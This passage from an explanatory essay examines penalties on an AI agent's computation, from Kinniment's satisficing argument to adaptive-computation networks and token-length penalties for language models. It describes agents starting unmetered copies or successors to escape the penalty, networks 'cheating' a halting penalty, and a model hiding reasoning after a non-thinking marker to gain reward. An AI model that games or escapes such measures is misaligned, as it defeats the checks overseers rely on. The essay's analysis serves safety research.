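Finally, the model assumes that all of the agent's search is metered. Suppose the agent could instead give up a fixed amount of value to start an unmetered copy, which would search without penalty and eventually find a plan worth almost 1. With metered search at a penalty of c = 0.02 per draw, the average plan is worth 0.9 and the penalties total 0.1 on average, which leaves 0.8. The agent therefore gains from starting the copy if it gives up less than 0.2 to do so, or √(2c) in general. At c = 0.0002, the limit is only 0.02. A higher penalty makes the agent search less, but it also gives the agent a stronger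 reason to avoid the meter.

### Can a poor measure protect itself?

Kinniment expects that agents could get around any measure of thinking that we know how to write down. She argues for using one anyway because the agent would have to think to find the loophole. If thinking is penalized and plenty of harmless plans are good enough, the agent will probably settle for one of those. Even a poor measure would then give some protection against loopholes, both in the measure itself and in the rest of the agent's goal. Arbital makes a similar point about measures of an AI's impact on the world, which are less likely to fail if the AI isn't trying hard to minimize them.

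We can quantify this argument with the stopping model. Suppose the top 0.1% of plans are all loopholes. The table gives the chance that the agent picks a loophole in a single decision and at least once in 100 decisions. The last column gives how much more reward the agent would get per decision if search carried no penalty.

| Price per draw | Average draws | Loophole in one decision | Loophole in 100 decisions | Gain from free search |
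|---|---|---|---|---|
| just under 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 1 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.5% | 39% | 0.2 |
| 0.0002 | 50 | 5% | 99% | 0.02 |
| 0.000002 | 500 | 50% | almost 100% | 0.002 |

The penalty protects the measure in this example, but only partly. An agent that accepts the first plan it draws still picks a loophole one time in a thousand. The example also assumes that the agent draws plans blindly. If its training has made delegation the first idea it considers, it will delegate however little it searches. Delegating may also take less effort than the alternatives. Arbital notes that even a sufficiently clever person who wanted to save effort might build an AI to do the work.

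Kinniment herself raises the main counter-argument, which is that a full escape lasts. Once the agent has moved its thinking to where it isn't measured, it has no reason to search less, so it goes back to maximizing. If the chance of escape is 1% per step, the chance of escaping within 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping that total below 1% would require a chance per step of at most about 0.01%. She concludes that the method would need a very low chance of escape, a limited number of steps or some additional safeguard. It therefore seems better suited to an AI that does one short task than to one that runs for years.

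Partial escapes make this worse. If the agent finds a way to think at a hundredth of the penalty, c falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, and its chance of picking another loophole rises from 0.5% to 5% per decision. Kinniment warns that such a cycle could suddenly turn a satisficing agent into a maximizing one. A small change in the strength of the penalty, or in the rewards the agent expects, might trigger it.

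The commenter who warned that the agent might build a copy of itself without the penalty also thought it might be possible to make the agent want all its successors to think efficiently, but that this seemed hard and might limit what the agent could do. Kinniment replied that her argument already allows for such loopholes, because an agent that searches less is less likely to choose one. This reply concerns only how soon the agent builds a successor. After that, the penalty on the original agent does not restrain the successor.

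### Networks that learn when to stop

Researchers have trained systems with a penalty on computation for about a decade, mainly to save resources. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) trained a network to control how many times it updates its internal state before answering. After each update, the network outputs a halting number between 0 and 1, and it stops once these numbers add up to 0.99. Training minimizes the network's error plus a penalty for each update.

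One task was to tell whether a list of 64 entries contained an odd number of 1s. Ordinary networks got almost 40% of the lists wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. When networks could make more updates and the penalty for doing so was low enough, the average error fell below 5%. In an addition task, the most efficient networks used about one update per digit. In sorting, the best networks cut the error from about 12% to 6% but needed roughly nine times as much computation. Graves also found that the networks' behavior depended heavily on the size of the penalty, and that it wasn't obvious how to choose a good one.

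In a footnote, Graves reports that networks learned to "cheat" a slightly different penalty, which treated each halting number as the probability of stopping at that update and penalized the expected number of updates. The networks set the first halting number just below the limit, then output zeros until a much later update. If the first number is 0.98 and the network stops at update 20, the expected number is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.38, so the penalty counts 1.38 updates although the network performs 20. The network's answer was an average that gave the last update very little weight, so the network made the numbers from that update much larger to compensate.

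The networks avoided the penalty without thinking about how to do so. Training found the method by repeatedly adjusting their weights, and the penalty applied only to the networks' updates, not to training's search. This is a problem for the self-protection argument, because a high penalty on an agent's thinking won't stop training from finding a loophole and storing it in the weights. Kinniment lists the role of training compute among the questions she hasn't worked out.

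In *PonderNet*, Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021) replaced the penalty on each step with a penalty on the KL divergence between the network's stopping probabilities and a chosen default distribution. Their network also answers from the step at which it stops, so it can't use the averaging trick. With a default distribution that averaged 10 steps, the network settled at about 3 steps on the odd-or-even task. On longer lists than it had trained on, it increased to 5 steps and was almost always right, while Graves's method did no better than chance. On a set of 20 question-answering tasks, it took 1,658 steps, compared with 10,161 for a similar network that used Graves's method.

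### Agents that pay for each decision

In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents that play Atari video games and lose a fixed amount of reward for each decision. A standard agent makes 12 decisions per second. Theirs also chooses how long to repeat each action, so it can make as few as 1.5. For each game, they set the penalty to the average reward per decision of a fully trained standard agent.

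The agent averaged 3.6 decisions per second, 3.4 times fewer than the standard agent, and scored higher on 75% of 46 games. Both agents trained for 40 million decisions, so the variable-rate agent usually saw much more of each game. To check whether deciding less often was enough alone, Orenstein and colleagues also trained a standard agent at a fixed 4 decisions per second. The variable-rate agent still did better, but on only 61% of 44 games. Some of its advantage therefore probably came from choosing when to decide. In Pong, for example, it usually made more decisions as the ball approached its paddle and fewer after hitting it.

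Orenstein and colleagues also varied the penalty per decision from a tenth of its usual value to ten times its usual value. As the stopping model predicts, agents made fewer decisions when the penalty was higher. A high penalty lowered the score in Breakout and Asterix but hardly affected it in Pong. The Breakout agent halved its decision rate early in training, before it had learned to play well, much as Kinniment's agent gives up on puzzles that are too hard.

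This experiment counts decisions, not time or energy. The same network makes every decision, so the agent can decide less often but can't use more computation on a particular decision. The agent also can't run computation elsewhere. The results therefore show that the penalty works when the model's assumptions roughly hold, but they don't test self-protection.

In *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026), a network can refine its internal state up to eight times before each action, and training penalizes the expected number of refinements. Across twelve tasks, the network averaged 3.3 refinements. It earned more reward than the best network with a fixed number of refinements on seven tasks, less on four and the same on one.

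To check whether the network used its extra refinements where they helped, the researchers forced it to act after one refinement in the situations where it would normally use the most. On the nine tasks where it had beaten a fixed network with the same eight-step limit, this lowered the reward by an average of 0.089, compared with 0.043 when they did the same in an equal number of randomly chosen situations. But the first test also removed more refinements. When both tests removed the same number, the difference shrank to about 0.012, so the evidence that the network uses its extra refinements where they help is fairly weak.

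The savings also depend on how much of the system's computation is measured. On a language task, the network used 49% fewer refinements than one that always used eight, but its total running time fell by only 7.8% because most of the computation happened in a separate language model that prepared the input, and the penalty didn't apply to that model. On one robotics task, training took 22% longer than it did for a network that always used eight refinements.

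### Charging language models for tokens

For language models, developers usually penalize the number of tokens. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form of the reward, which is 1 − γ × length for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At γ = 0.00001, a correct answer of 10,000 tokens earns 0.9, and halving its length raises this to 0.95. At γ = 0.0001, the 10,000-token answer earns 0, the same as a wrong one. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) warns that accuracy falls sharply if the penalty pushes answers below the length the model needs. Some developers try to avoid this by adjusting the penalty during training according to the model's accuracy, as *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes.

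A penalty on all tokens applies to both deliberation and execution. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that it penalizes useful reasoning steps as much as unnecessary ones. A model can also shorten its answer by guessing. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that a model that suggests search queries can save tokens by naming a popular query without using the input.

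Developers can reward a model for choosing when to reason instead of penalizing every token. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to begin each answer by choosing no, brief or long reasoning, with a token limit for each. The model kept using all three options, and its accuracy on a mathematics test stayed close to the original model's.

Without suitable limits, giving models a higher reward for correct answers that skip reasoning can produce hidden reasoning. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined models trained with this kind of reward. The training method classified an answer as "non-thinking" if it began with the marker that ends the reasoning section. One model learned to write the marker first and then reason after it. On a set of competition problems, its "non-thinking" answers averaged 10,845 tokens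 and its "thinking" answers averaged 11,976.

A single token limit for all "non-thinking" answers helps only a little, because a plain solution to a hard problem can be longer than the reasoning for an easy one. Gan and colleagues instead set a limit for each problem, at twice the average length of the model's final solutions when it reasoned openly first. During training, an answer that exceeded the limit received a lower reward than a wrong one. "Non-thinking" answers on the same competition problems then averaged 995 tokens. On every test set, fewer than 10% of these answers contained words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which suggest that a model is still reasoning. A model could reason without those words, but the limit would leave it much less room to do so.
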